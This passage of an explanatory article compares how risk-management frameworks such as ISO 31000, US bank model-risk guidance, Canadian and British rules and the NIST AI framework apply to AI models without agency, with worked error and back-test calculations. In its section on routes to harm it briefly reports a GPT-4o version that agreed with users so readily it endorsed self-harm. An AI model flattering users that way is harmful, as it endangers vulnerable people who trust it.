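# Applying risk-management frameworks to AI models that lack agency

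## What an AI model without agency is, and what risk management does

A non-agentic AI model is a trained program that returns an output when it receives an input and takes no further action. The output may be a number, a category, a paragraph, a picture or an amino acid sequence. A person, or another program that a person has set up, determines what happens next. Lenders, hospitals, laboratories and the public rely on such models every day.

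Risk management is the organised effort to find out how an activity could go wrong, decide how much of that risk is tolerable, and deal with the rest. A risk-management framework turns this into a documented procedure and makes particular people responsible for each part. Most frameworks were developed for older, simpler tools than today's AI models. People disagree about how well these frameworks fit a model that is very capable but does not act, partly because they understand agency differently.

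### Agency, model and system

Agency is the degree to which a system pursues a goal over several steps, choosing and taking actions with little human direction. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agentic systems, notes that no definition of an "AI agent" is generally accepted. The accounts of agency that are useful for managing risk treat it as a scale.

In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) identified four characteristics that increase a system's agency, particularly in combination. Underspecification is the ability to reach a goal without being told how. Directness of impact is the extent to which the system affects the world without a human in between. Goal-directedness means behaving as if built to achieve some measurable objective, and long-term planning means making decisions that depend on one another over time. They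 illustrate this with a literature review. With a search engine, the researcher types the queries, picks the papers, reads them and writes the notes. A more agentic system needs only the topic, so the researcher no longer has to choose the papers but also loses control over which ones are chosen.

Two years later, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) applied a similar idea in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grading systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much the system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. ChatGPT-3.5, used only for chat, scored 2, 2, 3 and 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools that let it operate a computer, scored 3, 3, 4 and 3. By these scores, even the plain chatbot has some agency, and it is as general as the system with tools. A chatbot's agency comes partly from its training. A language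 model that has only learned the statistics of human text has no goal, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), but developers usually give it some goal-directedness afterwards by training it to follow instructions and earn good ratings from people.

A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the software, tools, data and people around it. The glossary of *Singapore Consensus 2026*, a research agenda from Singapore's AI safety institute, makes a similar distinction, in which a model turns inputs into outputs and a system adds components such as a user interface or a content filter. Much of a system's agency comes from what is added to the model. A language model that could only answer one question at a time can book a flight once it has a browser, a memory and permission to keep going. "Non-agentic" therefore describes a model in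 a particular set-up, and the label may stop being accurate when the set-up changes.

Four examples show the range of AI models without agency. A credit scorer takes an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a probability of default. It does only this task and pursues no goals. A chatbot answering a single question can address almost any subject, but it affects the world through whoever reads the answer. An image generator produces a picture from a description. A protein-design model returns amino-acid sequences that should fold into a certain shape or bind to a certain target, which a laboratory must then make and test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, counts some models that may look like specialist tools as general-purpose AI, because people can adapt them to many tasks. These include image generators and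 models that predict the structure of many kinds of biological molecule.

All four systems are low on the scale of agency. They differ more in what comes between the output and its effect. For the protein model it is laboratory work, and for the chatbot it is a reader's judgement. For the credit scorer it may be a loan officer's review, or a line of code that rejects everyone below a cut-off. With the automatic cut-off, the system affects applicants very directly even though the model has no goal. For the image generator there may be no intermediate step, since a picture can do harm without anyone acting on it.

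### Four routes to harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that agents are more dangerous in one respect, because their failures can cause harm before a human can step in. But most of the ways AI can go wrong don't require an agent. In *The Unified Control Framework*, Eisenberg, Gamboa and Sherman (2025) compiled about fifty risk scenarios for businesses and filed only three under "AI Agency". They work for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and the count doesn't measure how severe each scenario is. A model that takes no action can still lead to harm in four ways.

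A model without agency can cause harm when it produces a wrong output and someone believes it and acts on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses among the documented results, and mentions an AI system that cited a non-existent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. Human review reduces this risk, but by less than it may appear to, because people tend to trust automated outputs too much, a tendency known as automation bias. In one randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they already thought well of AI. Relying on AI may also weaken the skills needed to check it. In a clinical study, doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after some months of working with AI support.

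A model's output may itself cause harm. A sexual image of a real woman, made without her consent, harms her even if every viewer knows it is fake. Singapore AISI reports that such incidents have greatly increased because open models have made video deepfake tools widely available and some commercial providers lack effective safeguards. Text can also cause harm. Chatbots have been involved in suicides, sometimes by reinforcing vulnerable people's harmful beliefs and plans. In April 2025, OpenAI's pre-release tests reportedly missed that a version of GPT-4o agreed with users far too readily, to the point of endorsing self-harm. Harm from text is harder to separate from the previous route, because the reader also acts.

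In misuse, people do harm with correct outputs, so making a model more reliable raises this risk even as it lowers the risk from wrong outputs. Criminals use generative models, which produce text, images or other content, for scams, fraud and blackmail. The gravest misuse is the development of biological weapons. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models after they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. By July 2026, Singapore AISI was warning that other developers were close to releasing similarly capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and which lack effective safeguards against this misuse.

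The remaining route to harm is many people relying on the same error. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a formal model that Kleinberg and Raghavan built in 2021, in which a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still lower overall welfare because its errors affect all of them at once. Buying from different suppliers helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance, and more accurate models overlapped more. The team then simulated a job market in which each firm picks a model at random and interviews the top-ranked quarter of applicants. With 20 firms, around 20% of applicants got no interview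 anywhere. If the rankings were independent, the figure would be 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3%.

How much that matters is in dispute. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026; the same Raghavan as above) argues that people have made too much of exclusion. If the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of applicants end up without work whether firms share an algorithm or use different ones, and an interview that leads to no job is worth little. The paper accepts that a set of varied algorithms draws on more information than a single algorithm of equal quality. But its defence depends on scarcity, and good medical answers are not rationed as jobs are. In medicine, shared error makes second opinions less useful, because a patient who checks a wrong answer with another model may well get the same answer.

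### The ISO 31000 cycle

The most general of the frameworks is *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) wrote it for any organisation and any type of risk. It is guidance, and ISO offers no certification against it. The 2018 edition is still current, but a third edition is at the committee-draft stage, and comments on that draft closed on 1 March 2026.

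ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the objectives are the organisation's own. The woman in the fake image is not a customer of the company that built the generator, so the company's analysis includes her injury only if the company decides to count it. The standard encourages companies to count such injuries, because it tells organisations to take account of their obligations and of stakeholders' views, and anyone a decision affects is a stakeholder.

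The procedure has six steps. In practice, organisations repeat them, consulting the people concerned and keeping records throughout. One example is a company that runs a health chatbot.

1. Context. The company settles what it is assessing and how much risk it will accept. Suppose the intended use is general health questions from adults, and the limit is five harmful events a day. It should fix the limit before it sees any results, and review it later.
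2. Identification. The company lists what could go wrong, whether or not the cause is under its control. The four routes to harm make a serviceable checklist.
3. Analysis. It estimates how likely each harm is and how serious. Say the chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers a day, 0.1% of them are seriously wrong, and people act on 5% of those. Then 1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 50 harmful events a day.
4. Evaluation. It compares the estimate with the limit. Fifty is well over five, so the company has to do something, or study the matter further, or reconsider what it wants the chatbot for.
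5. Treatment. It chooses among several options: give up the activity, remove the source of the risk, make the harm less likely or less severe, share the risk through contracts or insurance, or knowingly keep it. (ISO also allows for taking on more risk in pursuit of an opportunity.) Here the company adds an automatic check that stops 80% of the seriously wrong answers before anyone reads them. That leaves 50 × 0.2 = 10 harmful events a day.
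6. Monitoring. It watches whether the estimates hold and the check keeps working, and goes back to an earlier step when they do not.

The check is a control, which ISO defines as any measure that maintains or modifies risk. In discussions of AI safety, the word nearly always means a measure that lowers the likelihood or severity of a harm. The ten events a day that get past the check are the residual risk, which the company should document and keep under review. They add up to 3,650 a year, which still exceeds the limit, so the company must treat the risk again or justify a higher limit.

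ISO notes in its definition of a control that controls may not always have the effect people intended or assumed. They can also create new risks. If the check wrongly stops 1% of sound answers, it withholds about 10,000 of them a day to catch 800 bad ones, and some of the people who get no answer will have needed it.

Two kinds of testing supply the evidence for this. Verification checks whether the developer built the system to its specification, and validation checks whether the system is fit for its intended use. Singapore AISI gives the engineers' shorthand: "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" Suppose the specification requires the chatbot to draw only on approved leaflets, and testers verify that it does. If parents then misread what it tells them about a child's fever, the system has passed verification but failed validation. Validation is easier for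 a credit scorer, which has a narrow intended use, than for a chatbot that will discuss anything, because testers need a stated use to test against.

### Which of the figures anyone knows

The chatbot calculation multiplies four numbers, and the company can read just one of them, the count of answers, off its own servers.

Clinicians have to estimate the error rate by grading a sample of answers, and rare errors need large samples. If they grade 3,000 answers and find three that are seriously wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.02% to 0.29%. If no check catches these errors, that means 10 to 146 harmful events a day. The estimate also depends on which questions are in the sample and what the graders count as serious. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions.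 That is 190 times the 0.1% rate in the example, although "potentially harmful" is a looser label than "seriously wrong", which probably accounts for some of the gap.

A company usually has to guess what share of people act on a wrong answer, because it doesn't learn what they do after closing the window, such as whether someone who asked about tablets took them. There is also little reason to expect the share to be constant. If the results of the experiment on automation bias apply here, the share will be higher when checking is tedious and among people who like AI.

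The 80% figure comes from trials in which somebody already knew which answers were wrong. The check is often itself a language model, which brings back the problem of shared errors. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because a judge that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as right.

The multiplication also assumes that people are no more likely to act on the errors the check misses than they would have been to act on the ones it stops. This is doubtful, because a plausible error is harder for the check to catch and easier for a reader to believe. The table varies the assumptions, using values chosen only for illustration.

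| Change to the example | Harmful events a day after the check |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 0.3% of answers are seriously wrong, not 0.1% | 30 |
| People act on 15% of the errors that get through, not 5% | 30 |
| The check catches 50%, not 80% | 25 |
| All three at once | 225 |

The calculation also covers only one of the four routes. It doesn't account for someone who deliberately misuses the chatbot, rephrasing the request until it works, or for a thousand people receiving the same wrong answer on the same afternoon. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are difficult to quantify, especially when the consequences are severe, and recommends using a combination of techniques.

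There are four main views on what to do about such models. The first is that existing model risk management, which banks and their supervisors developed for quantitative models, is enough if people apply it properly. The second is that general-purpose models have no fixed use to validate and so need their own framework, of the sort the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been writing. The third is that the lack of agency itself lowers the risk, at least while it lasts. The fourth is that capability matters more than agency, because a sufficiently capable model is dangerous in human hands even if it never acts on its own.

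## The view that existing model risk management is enough

Banks use quantitative models to decide who gets a loan, what a bond is worth and how much capital to hold. They developed model risk management to limit losses from models that are incorrect or misused. Some people in banking think it already suits AI models, or would with small changes.

### The case for it

Supporters of this view argue that a model without agency usually changes nothing until somebody uses its output to make a decision, so an organisation that controls the decision controls most of the risk. Banks already have procedures for this. They write down what each model is for, have someone other than its builder test it, limit who may use it, and compare its predictions with what happens later. These procedures don't depend on the type of model. A bank can use a default probability from a neural network in the same lending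 decision as one from a 1990s scorecard, and it can compare the accuracy of the two using the same repayment records.

US supervisors have long described the risk in these terms. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, wrote its main guidance on model risk jointly with the Federal Reserve. *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) defines model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs". It gives two main causes: a model may contain errors, or people may use a sound model for something it does not suit, such as a new product or a market that has since changed. ("Misused" here means misapplied, not used for crime.) The guidance also tells banks to look at their models together, because models that share data or assumptions can all fail at once.

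Wrong outputs and shared errors are two of the four routes to harm, and bank supervisors had written about both more than a decade before chatbots became common. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), a lobby group, drew on this history when the government asked about obstacles to AI. It called the existing federal framework "well-positioned to accommodate AI", although it also wanted regulators to be clearer about what they expected. Similarly, Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, points out in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners already have tools for checking that these systems operate safely, even though federal agencies have not written rules for banks' use of AI.

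The case is weaker for the other two routes. If a bank's chatbot upsets or misleads a customer directly, there is no employee decision in between for the bank to intercept. A bank's procedures also do little against a fraudster who uses someone else's model to imitate a customer's voice.

### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

The OCC issued examination guidance on credit-scoring models in 1997 and on model validation in 2000. According to an American Banker opinion article, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, banks went into the 2008 financial crisis relying on risk and valuation models that underestimated how far losses would move together under stress, and too few people inside the banks were independent enough to question them. The OCC and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on 4 April 2011. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve's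 covering letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017.

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It keeps most of the ideas in SR 11-7 but is less demanding. Banks were expected to review every model at least once a year under SR 11-7, whereas SR 26-2 sets no interval and lets the frequency depend on the model. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they state that failing to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. They can still act against a bank that breaks the law, or whose poor management of models makes it unsafe or unsound.

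The definition of a model is narrower too. It now covers a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach that applies statistical, economic, or financial theories" and turns input data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex", and it also covered methods based on mathematical theories. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that the agencies also explicitly excluded simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet sum, and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. The definition therefore includes a formula that estimates a borrower's chance of default but excludes a line of code that blocks applications with a missing signature.

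The agencies also narrowed the definition of model risk. The 2011 definition included damage to a bank's reputation, but the 2026 definition covers only "adverse financial consequences". The Federal Reserve had already dropped reputational risk from its bank examinations in June 2025. If a faulty model wrongly refuses someone a loan, that person is harmed, but the refusal counts under the new definition only if it costs the bank money. Fair-lending law may protect that person, but it is a separate set of rules with its own tests.

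### Deciding which models matter

A large bank may have hundreds of models and cannot examine them all equally closely. SR 26-2 sorts them using four terms:

- Inherent risk comes from the model itself: its complexity, its assumptions, and the quality and limits of its data.
- Exposure is how much the output matters to the bank's business decisions. A bank can measure it, for instance by the size of the loan portfolio the model covers.
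- Purpose is what the bank uses the model for. The agencies generally see more risk in a model that helps to meet a regulatory requirement or manage financial risk.
- Materiality combines exposure and purpose. The overall model risk is the inherent risk considered in the light of materiality.

A complicated model can thus need less attention than a simple one. Suppose a bank uses a neural network to predict which customers will open a marketing email, and a three-variable formula to estimate losses on $20 billion of mortgages. The neural network has more inherent risk, but its failure would only lead to unwanted emails. The bank could list it, monitor its performance, and occasionally check that nobody has started using it for anything more important. The mortgage formula needs a full examination. Purpose alone can make a model material, so a small model that feeds a regulatory calculation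 may need as much work as the mortgage formula.

Concentrating effort on material models is sensible for AI, since it stops a bank from treating every neural network as high-risk. It also gives the bank a lot of discretion. CRA (2026), a consultancy, warns that banks must be able to defend their choices about which models are material, and that many will find it hard to quantify exposure.

The size of a portfolio is also a poor guide to how badly a model can hurt a person. A model that flags accounts for closure might affect only 2,000 customers with small balances, but some of them could become unable to pay their rent. The guidance allows a bank to consider this harm, but the definition of exposure doesn't require it to.

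### Effective challenge and validation

Supervisors expect someone in the bank to question the people who built a model. The guidance calls this effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective experts who can get the model changed. SR 11-7 lists incentives, competence and influence as its conditions. Reviewers should have no stake in the model's approval, know enough to find its faults, and be senior enough that the bank acts on their findings. SR 26-2 has nearly the same list, but puts the rigour of the review ahead of the reviewers' position in the organisation.

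A lending manager whose bonus depends on loan volume has little reason to complain about a model that underestimates defaults, because more loans are approved as a result. SR 11-7 warned that people who use a model are less likely to question results that favour them, and may conclude that the model is sound because business looks good.

Most of the challenge takes place during validation, which has three parts.

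To assess conceptual soundness, reviewers ask whether the model's design, including its method, assumptions and data, makes sense for the intended use. They may change an input slightly to see whether the output moves by a reasonable amount. If a 1% rise in income doubles an applicant's predicted chance of default, something is wrong. When a model's theory is hard to assess, reviewers can use other evidence under SR 26-2, such as interpretability measures or comparison with other models.

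Outcomes analysis compares a model's outputs with what actually happened. Back-testing, the best-known form, makes this comparison over a period that the developers did not use to build the model, so the model cannot do well merely by fitting its development data.

Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as products, customers and markets change. One useful signal is how often employees override it. If loan officers keep reversing its decisions and turn out to be right, SR 11-7 suggests the model probably needs revision.

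Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank must use one sooner, the agencies advise it to tell users about the model's limitations and to restrict the model's use or monitor it more closely.

### A back-test, step by step

Suppose a model gives each of 10,000 car loans a 2% chance of default within a year. By the end of the year, 250 borrowers have defaulted.

The expected number of defaults was 10,000 × 0.02 = 200. If borrowers default independently, the standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 14, so the actual total of 250 was 50 ÷ 14 ≈ 3.6 standard deviations above the forecast. If the model were correct, the total would fall between about 173 and 227 in 95% of cases, and would reach 250 or more about three times in 10,000.

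Under SR 11-7, the bank should then work out why the forecast was wrong. The model may have left out an important factor or been misspecified in some other way, or the difference may be random. A validator would probably begin by checking the records, because the model may be fine if its developers counted a loan as in default after 90 days without payment and the bank's new software counts it after 60.

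The validator next checks the assumption that defaults are independent, because borrowers lose their jobs in the same recessions. If the correlation between any two borrowers' defaults is just 0.001, the standard deviation rises from 14 to 14 × √(1 + 9,999 × 0.001) ≈ 46, and 250 defaults are only 1.1 standard deviations above the forecast. Whether 250 defaults are strong evidence against the model therefore depends on the correlation, which the validator cannot estimate from a single year of data. The validator needs more years, or figures from other lenders. If defaults rose by a quarter across lenders, the economy is the likely cause, although the bank may still want a model that anticipates bad years.

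Suppose other lenders had a normal year. The validator then looks for groups of loans in which the errors are concentrated:

| Where the loans came from | Loans | Expected defaults | Actual defaults | Standard deviations above forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank's branches | 8,000 | 160 | 163 | 0.2 |
| A new online broker | 2,000 | 40 | 87 | 7.5 |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 250 | 3.6 |

The model works for branch customers but fails for the broker's customers, perhaps because its developers had no such borrowers in their data. In the guidance's terms, the bank has extended the model beyond its original use. The bank could stop using the model for the broker's loans, raise the predicted risk of those loans by hand, or rebuild the model with data on where each loan came from. Before switching to a revised version, it should run the old and new versions side by side and compare their predictions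 with actual defaults.

How urgently the bank should do this depends on materiality. If each default costs $8,000, the extra 50 cost $400,000, which is very little for a bank with $30 billion in assets. The test shows that the model is wrong about some borrowers, but not that the error is important. The error would be more worrying if the bank planned to buy ten times as many loans from the broker.

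### Why the method needs a measurable outcome

The back-test works because the bank records each default and its date, whatever anybody thinks of the model, and because the forecast and the event are in the same units. But the evidence is incomplete, since the bank never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It also can't wait for the full result of a 30-year mortgage, so SR 11-7 recommends adding early-warning measures, which might include payments missed in the first few months.

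Suppose a language model drafts letters explaining to customers why the bank refused them a mortgage. No later event shows what a letter should have said. The bank could count complaints, but a customer who believes a misleading explanation has no reason to complain. Asking employees to grade 1,000 letters is worth doing, but the result depends on the graders, as with the health chatbot's answers. Agreement with a second language model is less reassuring than agreement between independent methods, since Kim and colleagues found that language models often make the same mistakes.

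Other uses of the same language model are easy to check. If it reads payslips and reports the applicant's monthly income, bank employees can compare its figures with the payslips. If it sorts complaints by subject, they can sort a sample themselves and count the disagreements. Whether a bank can test outcomes depends largely on what it asks the model to do.

### What footnote 3 covers

The agencies set a different boundary in SR 26-2. Footnote 3 excludes generative AI and agentic AI from the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Under the footnote, a bank's wider risk management should determine the controls for any tool outside the guidance, while the principles apply to traditional statistical models and "non-generative, non-agentic AI models".

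To be in scope, an AI model therefore has to be both non-generative and non-agentic. A machine-learning model that scores card payments for fraud meets both conditions. The agencies exclude a language model that only drafts text because it is generative, even though it has no agency in any practical sense. An employee asks for a draft, reads it and decides whether to send it. The agencies' stated reason for the exclusion is that the technology is new and changing quickly, which has nothing to do with agency.

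The footnote makes little difference to a program that only drafts letters. A letter is not a quantitative estimate, so the program would fall outside the main definition anyway. It also fell outside the 2011 definition, which required a quantitative output. A footnote in SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance, said that banks should still subject approaches that were not models to "a rigorous control process".

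The 2026 footnote makes more difference when a generative model produces a number. Suppose a bank gives a language model an applicant's file and asks for the probability of default. The bank could back-test this quantitative estimate exactly as it would test a scorecard's. On a plain reading, footnote 3 still excludes the model because it is generative, even though a less accurate scorecard doing the same job would be in scope. SR 26-2 doesn't define "generative" or "agentic", so a bank could perhaps argue that a language model used only for scoring isn't generative AI in the relevant sense. But a bank with a good testing method and a suitable outcome to test against shouldn't have to win that argument before it knows which guidance applies.

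### The objection, and the agencies' answer

RealClearMarkets' *Bank Regulatory Rules Perilously Bereft of AI Guidance* (2026) criticized regulators for removing generative and agentic AI from the rulebook just as banks were building AI into lending, trading and risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised that the agencies would "in the near future" ask the industry for information about its use of AI, but they set no date.

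The American Banker article makes a more careful version of the complaint. It accepts that SR 11-7 suited older statistical models and that applying it rigidly to language models was slowing down sensible projects. But it objects that the agencies removed the old framework without replacing it. It also doubts that calling a document guidance makes it optional. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule. The article predicts that examiners will keep asking how a bank tests its generative AI and who challenges the results.

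Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, explained the agencies' position in *Artificial Intelligence in the Financial System* (2026). She said that supervisors had gradually stretched the old guidance to cover things it was not meant for, and that new technologies may need a different approach. She expects banks to rely on their other risk-management and governance practices for generative and agentic AI. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (2026), Chris Stanley likewise tells bankers that the speed of change may make definitive guidance impractical, but that banks still have to deal with the risks.

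Later events partly support this, as the gap that critics described in the spring has narrowed. By June 2026 examiners were asking about AI during routine bank examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. In September the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). The OCC (2026) also has a framework for examiners, with a component called "Model Risk Management Extensions".

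The exclusion also changes less than it might seem to, because SR 26-2 doesn't bind even the banks and models it covers. A bank can still apply effective challenge to its letter-writing program, and probably should, but it has no agreed account of good practice for that program. General governance covers naming a responsible person, keeping records and setting limits, but a bank can't use it to determine how many misleading letters in 10,000 are too many, or how to find them.

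The agencies that wrote the guidance chose not to extend it to generative models, including those that take no action, which is some evidence against the view that existing model risk management is enough. But they did not report that the old methods had failed on such models, and two other countries have made a different choice.

### British and Canadian guidance

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, treats model risk as a discipline in its own right. Its *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, sets out five principles for firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It took effect on 17 May 2024 and is still in force. The PRA's *Low Impact Amendments Finalisation April 2026* (2026) made only small changes, such as giving firms that receive this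 permission for the first time 12 months to meet the expectations. The principles do not single out any technology, but Financial Institutions News reports that the regulators deliberately included factors relevant to AI and intended to build on them in 2026.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) goes further in its *Guideline E-23*, which defines a model as something that applies assumptions or statistical techniques, including AI, and "processes input data to generate results". The previous version covered only quantitative estimates, according to the law firm DWW. A summary or a letter is a result, so a language model that only writes text is in scope. OSFI published the new version in September 2025, but it does not take effect until 1 May 2027, so it has not yet been tested in practice.

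Financial institutions objected during the consultation that the definition was too broad, but OSFI deliberately kept it broad. The institutions also asked whether they could exempt low-risk uses, such as having ChatGPT summarise documents, from the requirements for high-risk models. OSFI left each institution to decide this through its own risk ratings. A model with negligible risk can avoid most of the process, but the institution has to identify it first and record why it is exempt.

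In Canada, OSFI suggests autonomy as one factor in a model's risk rating, alongside complexity, effects on customers and the reliability of the data. A more autonomous model can therefore get a higher rating and closer scrutiny under the same guideline, whereas the US guidance excludes agentic models. The Canadian approach fits better with the idea that agency is a matter of degree. It also means that banks don't have to decide exactly when a chatbot with added tools becomes an agent.

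The table shows how the three sets of guidance would apply to some typical bank tools. The entries are interpretations of the definitions, because no regulator has ruled on these examples.

| Tool | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) | E-23 (from May 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical credit scorer | In | In | In |
| Machine-learning fraud score | In | In | In |
| Language model that drafts letters | Out, but needs rigorous control | Out | In, according to risk |
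| Language model that estimates default risk | In | Out | In, according to risk |
| AI agent that approves small loans itself | In, at least for its estimates | Out | In, with autonomy as a rating factor |

OSFI's version is the better test of whether existing model risk management is enough, because it applies the method to generative models. It specifies who is responsible for a model and how closely the model must be examined. It also makes few allowances for models that banks buy from others. Institutions asked to validate vendors' updates after putting them into use. OSFI refused a general grace period, though an institution may allow exceptions for limited uses. That could be demanding for a bank that rents a language model that the vendor changes every few months.

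The guideline is less helpful on the test itself. When institutions asked OSFI what it expected for generative models compared with traditional ones, it replied that its principles do not vary with the type of algorithm. A bank that uses a language model to summarise documents must therefore decide for itself what counts as a wrong summary. Leaving out a borrower's second mortgage would be a serious error in a summary for a credit committee but might be right in one for the marketing department.

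## The view that general-purpose models need a framework of their own

Supporters of the second view think general-purpose models need separate rules because the companies that train them know much less about how they will be used than the organisations that deploy them. A bank that uses a language model to summarise loan files knows what the model's task is. But the same model may also be writing a school essay for one person and explaining a blood test to another, and the company that trained it doesn't know either of them.

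### The case for it

Validation depends on a stated use, but a general chat model has none, or has one so broad ("answering questions and helping with writing") that it excludes almost nothing. Without a specific use, the tester can't say which errors are serious or how many are tolerable. For example, an invented detail is an error in a medical summary but is expected in a short story.

One remedy is to list the likely uses and test them all, but the list grows quickly. For example, 200 tasks, 10 kinds of user and 20 languages make 40,000 combinations. If graders spent two minutes on each of 500 answers per combination, they would need about 670,000 hours, or a year's work for more than 300 people. A second language model could grade the answers more cheaply, but language models tend to make the same errors.

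The list would also be incomplete, and the missing uses may cause a disproportionate share of serious errors. Suppose the model gives 1,000,000 answers a day, 95% for listed uses and 5% for uses nobody thought of. If 0.1% of the answers for listed uses are seriously wrong, and 1% of the rest, that makes 950 errors from listed uses and 500 from unlisted ones. Unlisted uses then produce about a third of the errors, and none of those appear in the test results. These rates are made up, but a higher error rate for unlisted uses is plausible because developers tend to fix the faults they have tested for.

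Another argument is that a model's developer and the companies that use it know different things. A bank that rents a model usually can't inspect its training data, and the developer can't see the bank's loan files. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) says that companies using a pre-trained model for a particular purpose may not recognise that this use carries risks the developer did not foresee. Rules that apply only to the bank leave out the developer, which knows the most about the model.

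Supporters of existing model risk management can answer that whoever deploys the model can state its use. The Canadian guideline relies on this, since each institution rates and validates its own uses. This answer is good for banks and hospitals but much weaker for a public chatbot, which the developer offers directly to millions of people who each decide the use when they type a question. Even for banks, leaving everything to the customer is wasteful. If a model tends to invent sources, the developer can work on that fault once, whereas a thousand customers would each have to discover it.

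### NIST's four functions

In a 2020 law, Congress directed NIST to write the framework, and the agency published version 1.0 in January 2023. It is voluntary, and any organisation that builds or uses AI can apply it.

NIST's framework takes a broader view of harm than the bank guidance does. It defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be, and it counts harm to individuals, communities, society and the environment. It therefore covers harm to the woman in the fake image from the start, whereas ISO 31000 allows a company to leave her out of its analysis.

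The core of the framework is a list of 72 things an organisation should have in place, in four groups that NIST calls functions:

- Govern is about the organisation. It names the people responsible for AI risk, trains them, keeps an inventory of AI systems, plans for failures in products bought from others, and decides how to retire a system safely.
- Map is about context. The organisation records what a system is for, who will use it and where, what its limits are, and whom it could help or harm.
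- Measure is about evidence. The organisation chooses tests for the risks it has mapped, starting with the most significant, and involves people who did not build the system.
- Manage is about decisions. The organisation decides whether to go ahead, ranks the risks, responds to them, and prepares to switch the system off if necessary.

Map and Measure together cover roughly what ISO calls context, identification and analysis, and Manage covers most of the rest. Organisations can carry out the functions in any order and should repeat them, though NIST expects most to set up Govern and then begin with Map.

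### A chat model in the framework

A company about to release a general chat model to the public can carry out most of the Govern function without knowing what anyone will ask the model. It can make an executive responsible, decide who can stop the release, and set up a channel for complaints. The exception is setting its risk tolerance, the amount of risk it is ready to bear, which NIST describes as "highly contextual and application and use-case specific".

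The trouble starts with Map, as a comparison with a credit scorer shows. The entries are illustrations.

| What the company has to settle | Credit scorer | General chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and setting (Map) | Loan officers assess applicants for car loans | Anyone, for anything the terms of use allow |
| Scope of application (Map) | Car loans up to $50,000 in one country | No natural limit |
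| Likelihood and size of each harm in expected use (Map) | Past defaults and complaints give a starting point | Different for each use, and unknown for unlisted ones |
| Performance in conditions like those of real use (Measure) | Test on recent applications | Test on questions that may not resemble next month's |
| When to switch the system off (Manage) | When forecasts drift too far from actual defaults | Hard to say, since few results clearly conflict with "helping people" |

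The company can still truthfully enter "general assistance for adults" as the purpose on the form, but testers can't use that entry to decide what to test. This also affects the later functions, because in Measure the company tests the risks it identified in Map, and in Manage it determines whether the system achieves its intended purpose. NIST acknowledges that risk management is hard without knowledge of the context.

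A narrower statement of purpose doesn't solve the problem unless it changes what people do. The company could declare that the model is not for medical advice. If 2% of a million daily questions are still medical, people get 20,000 medical answers a day, and the declaration mainly affects who is to blame for the bad ones. Making the model decline such questions would limit medical use, but the company would also have to test whether it does so reliably, and some of the people turned away would have had nowhere better to ask.

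NIST foresaw part of this. One stated aim of Map is to anticipate risks from use beyond the intended use. In an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, NIST notes that the failures of large pre-trained models are harder to predict. It also acknowledges there that earlier frameworks could not deal with the risks of generative AI or with "off-label use", a term borrowed from medicine for using a product outside its approved purpose. Under the framework, organisations should also document any risk they will not or cannot measure. Map's failure is therefore partial, since a company can map the twenty most common uses of its chat model quite well, and an honest one will record that it has not mapped the others.

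### What the Generative AI Profile adds

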